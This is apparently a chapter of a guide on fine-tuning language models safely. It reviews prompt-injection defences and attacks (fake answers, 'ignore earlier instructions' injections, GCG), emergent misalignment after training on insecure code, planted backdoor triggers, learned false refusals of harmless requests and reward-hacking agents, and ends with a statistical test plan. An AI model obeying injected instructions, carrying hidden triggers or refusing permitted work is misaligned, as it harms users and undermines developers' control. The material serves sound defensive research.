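Models that write text can also learn to resist injections they haven't seen. *StruQ* (2024) describes a defence in which a program uses special tokens to separate the trusted instruction from the untrusted data, and removes any copies of those tokens from the data. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow instructions only in the trusted part. Half of the training examples contain no injection. Most of the others have an instruction from another example added to their data, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the original task look finished. The target is always the answer to the trusted instruction.

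The tests measured how often an injected instruction could make the model print a particular word. Training on different attacks, without the filtering program, again sometimes improved robustness to other attacks and sometimes reduced it. The table shows the results for Llama-7B. Attack success is the success rate of the strongest of six handwritten attacks, and quality is how often a judge preferred the model's answers on ordinary tasks to a reference model's.

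| Attacked examples in training | Attack success | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 67.2% |
| Added instruction | 16% | 66.0% |
| Added instruction telling the model to ignore earlier ones | 6% | 64.3% |
| Fake answer, then an instruction | 3% | 66.1% |
| Wrong section markers, which the model should reject | 70% | 60.3% |
| Added instruction and fake answer | 0% | 66.0% |
| Added instruction and wrong markers | 25% | 63.3% |

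Training a model to reject wrong section markers raised the strongest attack's success rate by 29 percentage points. With 208 test items, the margin of error on that increase is about 9 points, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain it. The training also made the model reject some legitimate requests. Adding wrong-marker examples to a mixture that already included plain injected instructions raised attack success from 16% to 25%, so developers should test each type of example before adding it.

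The full defence stopped almost every handwritten attack, including injections from a public hacking competition. Without the defence, those injections succeeded 52% of the time against Llama and 38% against Mistral-7B. It was less effective against attacks that an automated search had tailored to each item. When another language model wrote and refined the injections, their success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral. The success rate of GCG fell from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral.

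### Why some training examples generalise better

Protection seems to depend on the source of the injected instructions. BIPIA, a benchmark of prompt injections, includes a fine-tuning defence. *StruQ* reproduced this defence and found that injections telling the model to ignore earlier instructions succeeded 5% of the time on BIPIA's test data but 54% of the time on *StruQ*'s. The defence also lowered the model's quality score from 53.9% to 26.0%.

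*StruQ* suggests that the BIPIA model learned to tell injected instructions from trusted ones by their content instead of their position. The two differ in content in BIPIA's training data, so the model can succeed by ignoring certain kinds of instruction. StruQ takes both from the same dataset, so the only useful clue is where the instruction appears. This explanation is plausible, but the two defences also differ in their base models, section markers and use of clean examples. StruQ is also a competing defence, so the comparison is not independent.

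The invoice team could apply the same idea by taking injected instructions from the requests its model normally obeys. If every injection in the training data is about stealing passwords, the model may learn to ignore requests for passwords but still follow an instruction in an invoice to change the total.

A test of transfer needs attacks that differ from those in the training data. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Resist Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bradshaw and Capitella of the security company WithSecure fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 examples of emails and articles, many with injected instructions. The share of test attacks it resisted rose from 64% to 100%. But they describe this as resistance to patterns included in the training data and expect the model to remain vulnerable to others, so the result is almost no evidence of transfer. They also didn't check whether the model had lost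 any general ability.

### Penalising the wrong answer

*StruQ*'s training makes the right answer more likely but doesn't directly make the attacker's answer less likely. *SecAlign* (2024) argues that this is an important weakness when training models that write text. A two-label classifier can't raise the probability of one label without lowering the other's, but a model with a vocabulary of V tokens has Vᴸ possible answers of length L, so it can make the right answer more likely while the attacker's answer stays almost as likely as before.

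SecAlign therefore uses direct preference optimisation, the method described earlier that compares a preferred answer y⁺ with a rejected one y⁻. Here, y⁺ answers the trusted instruction and y⁻ obeys the injected one. The full loss also compares the model's probabilities p with those of the original model, p₀:

L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

SecAlign's training rewards the model for widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the desired answer and the attacker's answer, relative to the gap at the start of training. On Llama-7B, StruQ reduced the average log-probability of the attacker's answer to about −140, and SecAlign reduced it to about −300.

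SecAlign's training attacks were simple. About 90% just added an instruction to the data, and the rest also included a fake answer. Its developers used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, then tested them on attacks that weren't in the training data. The most successful automated attack worked 89% of the time on one undefended model and 97% on the other. StruQ lowered these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign lowered them to 1% and 8%. SecAlign didn't reduce the quality of either model's ordinary answers.

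The results for the undefended models also suggest that ordinary safety training doesn't provide much protection against prompt injection. Both models had already been through their developers' training, but even the handwritten attacks succeeded more than half the time. This isn't surprising, since an injected instruction may ask for something harmless, such as printing a word, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't obviously teach it to refuse harmless ones.

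SecAlign's low attack success rates don't hold when the attack is designed for this type of defence. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full access to the model's weights and knowledge of the whole prompt, and reached success rates of up to 70% against StruQ and SecAlign. They acknowledge that knowing the whole prompt is often unrealistic. An attacker could get the weights if they were public, but that wouldn't reveal the prompt. As with the image classifiers, the defences had seemed more robust than they were partly because the test attacks were weak.

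### Can a defence against one risk make another worse?

A defence can also affect risks unrelated to the attack it was built for. In *One Risk Down, Another Up* (earlier titled *From Defender to Devil?*), Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models, each with a defence against harmful answers, social bias or leaks of private information, and measured how the defence changed the other two risks.

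Meng and colleagues analysed 166 changes in risk, of which 83 were statistically significant increases, 45 were significant decreases and 38 were inconclusive. The 18 models they trained themselves, under similar conditions, had 42 increases and 37 decreases. The 14 models released by other developers had 41 increases and only 8 decreases. The finding that defences usually make other risks worse therefore comes mostly from the released models, which differ in many other ways.

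The purpose of the defence mattered too. The table covers the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained.

| Target of the defence | Other risks significantly increased | Other risks significantly decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 9 | 17 |
| Social bias | 22 | 8 |
| Privacy leaks | 11 | 12 |

The same defence can have opposite effects on different models. Training against harmful answers with direct preference optimisation raised Llama-3.2-1B's privacy risk score by 28.3%, meaning that its judgements about privacy became less like people's. It lowered the score by 8.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and by 3.3% on Gemma-2-2B. A team therefore can't assume that side effects seen in another model will appear in its own.

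These counts probably make side effects look more certain than they are. Meng and colleagues ran each model five times on the same prompts with different generation seeds. Their tests can show that two particular models differ, but not that the defence would cause the same change if they trained the model again. Some significant changes were also tiny, such as a 1.9% relative reduction in one measure of bias. With 166 tests at the 5% level, about eight would be significant by chance if no defence had any effect.

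They do provide better evidence for four large increases. For each, they trained a control on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a similar learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The table shows the relative change in risk from the original model.

| Model and defence | Risk measured | With defence | Maths control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, privacy (NPO) | Complying with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
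| Llama-3.2-1B, bias (Unbias) | Poor judgements about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bias (Unbias) | Poor judgements about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, bias (task vector) | Complying with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In all four cases, the defence increased the risk by more than the maths training did. But the maths training, which served as the control, also changed the risk, and in the Gemma model it accounts for about a third of the increase. The four cases aren't representative, because Meng and colleagues chose them for their large increases. The maths data also differ from the defence data in more than purpose, so a closer control would use the same kind of text as the defence data, without the examples that teach the defence.

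Whether a test reveals a side effect can depend on how direct its prompts are. One released version of Mistral, trained to unlearn harmful knowledge, was no more likely than the original to answer direct requests for private information. But when Meng and colleagues prompted it to complete real people's email addresses, leaks increased by 60.1%. The first test measures whether the model refuses and the second measures what it has memorized, so a developer who ran only the first would have missed the increase.

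Meng and colleagues also propose a way to reduce these side effects. They look for internal units that push the target risk and another risk in opposite directions, then freeze the weights connected to those units while training the defence. In five cases, this cancelled between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk, and the defence still met their criterion for its original purpose. Above 100%, the other risk ended up lower than before the defence. The method can't protect against a side effect that the developer doesn't know to look for.

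## What new failures can narrow fine-tuning create?

Narrow fine-tuning can make a model hostile on unrelated topics, make it refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, or teach it a format that it then uses in the wrong place. Tests of the original model's defences could easily miss these failures. Researchers have mostly produced the hostility with data designed to teach bad behaviour, while data intended to improve the model has caused the false refusals and misplaced formats.

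### Broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a successful jailbreak because harmless questions bring it out.

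They also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests, so training on code isn't enough to cause the problem.

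The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate in the original experiment was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% rate is the better guide to how often the model misbehaves. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

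### Answer formats that bring out the misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues noticed that their models misbehaved more in coding contexts. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

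| Model | Insecure code in training | Usual prompt | Python string requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A team that tested only the usual prompts would think these models were nearly safe. The Python string may not be the whole trigger, because the template also contained "COMPLETE CODE HERE", which appears in the insecure-code training prompts. A test of the format alone would request a Python string without those words. The experiment also doesn't show whether asking for JSON would have a similar effect.

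The subject of a prompt can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good data greatly reduced misaligned answers. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when asked for a Python string. That was still about ten times the rate without the request.

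One of the original controls also turned out to cause some misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for educational purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar educational note, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either kind of prompt. If the JSON invoice team's records are correct, its training data is similar to the secure-code control, so these experiments give the team little reason to expect emergent misalignment.

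The format of the bad data also affects how far the misbehaviour spreads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. Changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They say the content stayed the same, but their published example of the rewritten insecure code adds an assurance that the flaw is fine. Some of the reduction may therefore come from changes in content.

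Li and colleagues also found that models misbehaved most on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data. They measured this similarity before training, and its correlation with later misbehaviour averaged 0.73 in strength across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Misbehaviour on a single prompt is less predictable than this figure suggests, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. They also reported results from the internal layer with the strongest correlation, although other layers showed the same pattern.

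### How well does emergent misalignment replicate?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They had each model complete 240 neutrally worded sentences and scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower each model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant drop.

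| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4–120 | none | none |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models consistently show emergent misalignment, which may be too few. DeepSeek's base model dropped more than Qwen3-235B with both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B dropped about as much as Qwen3-235B with one seed and more with the other. Counting by the size of the drop would give four models.

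Larger models generally had larger drops, with a correlation of 0.67 that depended mostly on models above 200 billion parameters. But in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues used other harmful datasets to produce the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became misaligned. Their test questions are about safety and harm, so part of that result may be the trained behaviour itself.

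Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task without a significant drop in alignment. But a drop that isn't significant could still be real, and under adversarial prompts, Qwen3-235B's early version was about as misaligned as the final one. Lowering the learning rate also helped. At 3% of the default rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment fell from 2.38 points to 0.56.

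Other recent results vary by model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a separate study of open models that found misalignment rates well under 1%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that their susceptibility varied widely. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but newer models weren't consistently safer. All eight also became less coherent after training, and two lost more than five percentage points of general capability, so poor alignment scores may partly reflect broken answers.

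### Does the LoRA rank matter?

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that LoRA might cause the misalignment. Under this hypothesis, a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a malicious persona already in the model. If so, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks. It should be low at very low ranks, where the adapter can't learn much, and at very high ranks, where it can learn the skill directly.

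Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. Average misalignment did peak at a rank of about 50, but even there only around 2% of answers were misaligned. Most of the effect came from two questions, one about a wish and one about making money quickly, and other questions showed different patterns. Significant misalignment also remained at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts it would disappear.

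The fall at high ranks could be a side effect of the scoring. Models with higher ranks learned the coding task better, and models that learned it better more often answered ordinary questions with code snippets. The judge usually rated these answers as incoherent, and the misalignment count excluded incoherent answers, so this filter could have removed more of the misaligned answers at higher ranks. Cundy also compressed the model's weights to 4 bits for ranks above 192, which makes those runs harder to compare with the others.

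Evidence from other models doesn't support the hypothesis either. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment both with a single rank-1 adapter and with full fine-tuning. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) found no peak. They trained Gemma3-4B, which reads images and text, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. On unrelated questions about images, the model's misalignment score rose from 39.1 out of 100 at rank 8 to 70.7 at rank 128 and 71.4 at rank 256.

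These are average severity scores for the worst of three answers, so they can't be compared with Cundy's 2%. The rank-8 score also needs checking, because Gulati and Raval report the same number and margin of error for a different condition, in which only 10% of the training data was harmful. On text-only questions, the scores were much lower, at 1.2 for rank 8 and 41.2 for rank 128. This fits the finding that misbehaviour is worst on inputs that resemble the training data, which always included an image.

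Researchers also disagree about whether emergent misalignment is a new failure. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* argues that a model can learn the bad behaviour in its narrow setting alone, but that becoming bad in general is a more stable and efficient solution. A forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argues that the model loses the restraints added by its earlier training, which would make emergent misalignment another case of an old defence weakening. But general forgetting can't be the whole explanation, since training on secure code should also cause forgetting but had much less effect.

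### False refusals learned from safety examples

Safety examples can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how much of this comes from the form of the refusal. They fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the answers to the harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon, and how often it complied with a set of malicious ones.

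| Form of the safety answers | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the danger, no refusal | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Standard refusal, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusals, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% |

The neutral greeting did almost as much damage as the standard refusal, even though it doesn't refuse. It probably marked the safety answers as different from the ordinary ones. A model can learn to write such a marker in response to a few alarming words in the request, and then it goes on to explain the danger. Varying the refusals made the marker less uniform and reduced the problem.

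Removing the refusals didn't make the model noticeably easier to jailbreak. Average compliance across four jailbreak-style benchmarks was 20% with explanations alone and 21% with refusals and explanations. Explanations that named the specific request raised the two answer rates on harmless prompts further, to 80% and 72%, while compliance on the malicious set was 5%.

Kim and Kim also tied the refusal to a single keyword. In each version, only the safety answers to requests containing that keyword, about 51 of the 256, began with a refusal. They then asked 50 harmless questions for each keyword. The last column averages the four models whose refusals were tied to other keywords.

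| Keyword in the question | Answered, no refusals in training | Answered, refusals tied to this word | Answered, refusals tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 83.0% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42.0% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

Some of these drops are small, and the one for "kill" is only three questions. But all five are in the expected direction, and for four of the words the other models barely changed. For money, however, models answered fewer questions whichever word their refusals were tied to, so a learned refusal can spread beyond its own cue. Kim and Kim say that performance in the other categories remained comparable, which isn't true for money.

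*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that adding more templated safety data raised false refusals. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rate rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety examples made up 40% of the training set. The study varied the amount of safety data but didn't test other forms of refusal, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the templates.

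An ordinary format fine-tune without safety examples wouldn't cause this problem. The invoice team could still cause it by adding refusals in valid JSON, as suggested earlier, and wording them all identically. It would be safer to vary the refusals and have each one explain what is wrong with the specific request.

### New cues an attacker could exploit

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to change its behaviour in response to a particular word, phrase or format. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that someone who adds poisoned examples to the training data can reliably plant such a trigger in a LoRA adapter, and that the trigger can work even when its wording differs from the original. This is a risk for teams that download adapters from strangers. The poisoning was deliberate, so we can't infer from this result how often ordinary training data creates similar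 triggers by accident.

A requested answer format can trigger a failure that fine-tuning created. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer between a distinctive pair of tags. When new questions asked for the same tags, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. It behaved normally when they didn't.

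Attempts to prevent bad behaviour can also create new triggers. Inoculation prompting, one of the training methods compared earlier, adds an instruction that accounts for the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained the same model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This mostly removed the Hitler persona when there was no system prompt, but the persona returned almost 100% of the time when the instruction was used again. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered it. The rates varied widely between training runs, so one model's results would be a poor predictor of another's.

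*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that harmless data can also create cues in Tülu 3, an open chat model with public training data. In one of the model's maths datasets, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and 65% of answers used a Python maths library. When the researchers added LaTeX to new maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often. It couldn't run Python, so it made up the results, and its accuracy fell. Anyone who can add LaTeX to a question could cause this deliberately.

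### Formats that appear in the wrong place

Murray and colleagues also found that a model can carry an answer format over to questions where it doesn't belong. Tülu 3's training data includes tasks in which the model extracts information from a passage. The prompts have headings such as "Context:", and the answers are short, such as "YES" or "No". The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of those prompts, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often only one word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, hardly changed.

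This is good evidence that ordinary format training can cause harm, because nobody designed the data to teach bad behaviour. But Qwen2-7B differs from Tülu 3 in much more than the extraction tasks, so a better control would be Tülu 3 trained without them.

Murray and colleagues ran that kind of test on another habit, denying true claims about inventions. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples corrected questions that made false claims about inventions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the corrections from the training data, or adding similar questions about real inventions, made these false denials less common. In both cases the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

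Newer commercial models show similar confusions. Murray and colleagues built an automated search for behaviour in the wrong context, such as unrequested code or needless refusals, and found it in all seven models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The search kept refining the prompts that best triggered these failures, so its success rates don't show how often ordinary users would see them. The researchers also couldn't trace the failures to particular training examples because they didn't have access to the training data.

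In the Tokyo experiment described earlier, JSON training weakened refusals more than prose training did, which is the clearest measured case of a format displacing refusals. Murray and colleagues measured the length and accuracy of Tülu 3's short answers, but those measurements don't show whether the model also stopped expressing uncertainty. That seems a plausible risk, since a one-word answer leaves no room to express doubt. An invoice model trained only on complete records might similarly invent a missing date, so its training data should include incomplete invoices paired with outputs that leave the missing fields blank.

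## How can a developer test a fine-tuned model across a suite of attacks?

A developer can run the same prompts on the fine-tuned model and a control fine-tune, repeat the comparison over several training runs, and test each attack family separately. Attack success alone isn't enough, because a broken model or a judge's errors can produce the same number as a real change in robustness. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges can make a fair comparison impossible.

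For the team with the JSON invoice model, the test has seven steps:

1. Fine-tune several copies of the original model on invoices with JSON answers, and several more on the same invoices with the same facts written as prose.
2. Choose the attack families, and keep some of them out of all training and tuning.
3. Write down the analysis before seeing any results.
4. Run the original model and every fine-tuned copy on identical items.
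5. For each family, record attack success alongside measures of ordinary performance.
6. Check a sample of the scores by hand.
7. Calculate the difference between the JSON and prose models for each family, with an interval and a correction for the number of families.

### The three models

The prose model is the control fine-tune. Its training answers give the same supplier, date and total as the JSON answers, but in sentences.

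| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Prose model minus original | The effect of further training on this content |
| JSON model minus prose model | The effect of the format |
| JSON model minus original | The total change that users will meet |

The JSON and prose answers will differ in length, so the team can't match both the number of examples and the number of tokens. It should match the examples and training steps, and report the token counts. It should also use the same search on invoice accuracy to choose each model's learning rate and stopping point, before running any attacks.

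Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used another control that the team could add. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the human-written answers. The process of fine-tuning therefore explains little of the damage, which must come mostly from what is new to the model in the human-written answers.

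The tests should cover every setting that users could encounter. If the deployed prompt asks for JSON, the developer should test all three models with that prompt, then repeat the same items without the JSON request.

Models that can reason before answering need testing with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful, then tested whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, the model gave an acceptable answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a control trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. An invoice dataset is unlikely to have such a large effect, but these results show that a test in one setting can't replace a test in the other.

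### Choosing the attacks

For the invoice team, injections matter most, because anyone can send an invoice. Khan and P found that the most effective single injection against Laya was a block of JSON that looked like a model's own output. It made their fine-tuned version choose the attacker's option on 61% of items, compared with 27% to 45% for the five newly worded commands. A model trained to write JSON might be more likely to copy such a block, so the team should include one in its tests. English injections also worked better in a multilingual set of texts (52%) than in the main test sets (30%), so the suite should include invoices in other languages.

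Public suites can supply many of the other items. Researchers used all of the following in 2026, but their maintainers may have stopped updating them, so the team should record each suite's version and date.

| Suite | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests, with tools for automated attacks | Conversations over several turns, agents |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories, plus rephrased versions | Harmless requests, so it can't measure over-refusal |
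| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that look harmful, and 200 harmful ones | Enough items to detect small differences |
| OR-Bench | Thousands of harmless requests that look harmful, and a smaller toxic set | Injections, agents |
| WildJailbreak | Synthetic requests, harmful and harmless, plain and disguised | Real user traffic |
| Khan and P's catalogue | 81 edits of classification items, including injections, character edits and floods | Automated searches for new attacks, agents |

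Prompts from a public suite may also be in the training data. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows in the Aegis 2.0 dataset had the same prompt as a training row, and 34 of those had a different label. They removed the duplicates before testing.

None of these suites tests a model that can take actions, such as approving a payment. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat during training on coding tasks. Further safety training made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. If the invoice model can trigger payments, the team needs its own tests with dummy accounts, scored by the actions the model takes.

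The team should keep at least two attack families out of the training data, the prompt design and any filter, as Khan and P did with Laya. It's easy to cheat by accident, so before they produced any held-out results, Khan and P recorded a hash of their filter's code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

Alderete and colleagues froze their analysis plans in the same way. The invoice team's plan should specify the main comparison, the smallest change that would matter, and the rules for excluding failed training runs and counting unreadable answers.

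### What to record besides attack success

For each model, the team should also measure accuracy on invoices that contain no attack, and how often the model refuses harmless requests, refuses plainly worded harmful requests, gives its most common answer, and produces output that can't be parsed.

Together, these separate explanations that attack success alone would confuse.

| What happened | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Clean accuracy | Further sign |
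|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real loss of robustness | Fewer | About the same | About the same | Hand labels confirm it |
| Shifted threshold | Fewer | Fewer | About the same | The model separates the two kinds of request as well as before |
| Collapse | Almost all or almost none | About the same share | Lower | One answer dominates |
| Lost capability | Often fewer | Often fewer | Lower | Incoherent or unreadable answers |
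| Scoring error | Either | Either | About the same | Hand labels disagree with the scores |

The difference between a real loss and a shifted threshold is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the control refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A simple measure of how well it separates them is

d = z(H) − z(F)

where H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests refused, and z turns a share into the matching point on a normal curve. The control has d = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. A JSON model that refuses 80% and 4% has d = 2.59, so it separates the two as well as the control and is just less inclined to refuse. A model that refuses 80% and 10% has d = 2.12, which is a real loss. The calculation assumes that the model's inclination to refuse follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of request.

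A system prompt that encourages caution might correct a shifted threshold, but not a real loss.

Clean accuracy can also show how much capability a model lost when it appeared to become safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a LoRA adapter after training to preserve safety. Their most accurate ordinary LoRA version of Llama 8B solved 68.5% of GSM8K maths problems and gave unsafe answers 6.9% of the time. The safest SafeLoRA version cut unsafe answers to 2.5% but solved only 49.7% of the problems. Most developers would probably prefer the most accurate SafeLoRA version, which solved 67.8% and gave unsafe answers 3.2% of the time.

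Lost capability can be harder to spot in replies to harmful requests, because those requests have no correct answer to compare with. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. They used GPT-2, which may assign a low probability even to good JSON, so the invoice team should compare the replies' perplexity with that of valid invoice answers. The researchers also suggest rewriting safety tests in the task's format. The invoice team could put harmful requests in the notes field of an invoice.

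### How many prompts does the test need?

Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of prompts against the prose model, and the team wants to detect a rise to 15%. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To meet both targets, the team needs enough prompts that the 5-point difference equals about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection.

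If each model gets its own random prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of prompts per model. Setting 2.8 times this equal to 0.05 gives about 680 prompts.

Using the same prompts for both models can reduce this number considerably. Suppose the attack newly succeeds on 7% of prompts, meaning it works on the JSON model but not on the prose model, and newly fails on 2%. The difference is still 5 points, but the other 91% of prompts no longer add noise. The standard error is now about

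√((b + c) / n)

with b = 0.07 and c = 0.02, so about 280 prompts are enough. The team would expect about 20 new successes for the attacker and 6 new failures.

The saving depends on how similarly the models behave. If their weaknesses were unrelated, the attack would newly succeed on 13.5% of prompts and newly fail on 8.5%, and the team would again need almost 700 prompts. Miller (2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever possible in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, since even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions.

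Small test suites can miss large changes. Kaplan's test of harmful requests used 35 HarmBench questions and could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points. After training on correct medical advice, the model's refusal rate fell from 87% to 79%, but the test couldn't distinguish that drop from noise. Reporting such a result as "no significant change" without the confidence interval would be misleading.

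Rephrased prompts add less information than new ones. If the team puts 100 harmful requests into six jailbreak templates each, it has 600 prompts, but the results for one request will tend to agree. With m versions of each request and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 600 prompts give only about as much information as 171 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for such groups made standard errors on real benchmarks up to three times larger. The simplest solution is to calculate the confidence interval by resampling requests, keeping all versions of each request together.

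Asking for several answers to each prompt also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares many pairs of models and finds that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In an example from Miller, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number could cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, because that changes the behaviour under test and can make the results more variable.

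The team can measure the remaining noise by testing the same model twice. Kaplan did this with 40 model versions and settings. The two results typically differed by about 3 points on one set of questions, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

### Testing many families

Each additional attack family is another chance of a false alarm. If a team tests 13 independent families at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

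1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

Holm's correction keeps this chance at 5% or below, even if the families aren't independent. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as inconclusive.

With the correction, the team would need about 500 paired prompts per family, instead of 280, to detect the same 5-point rise at the strictest cut-off. It may therefore make sense to test fewer families, or to name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

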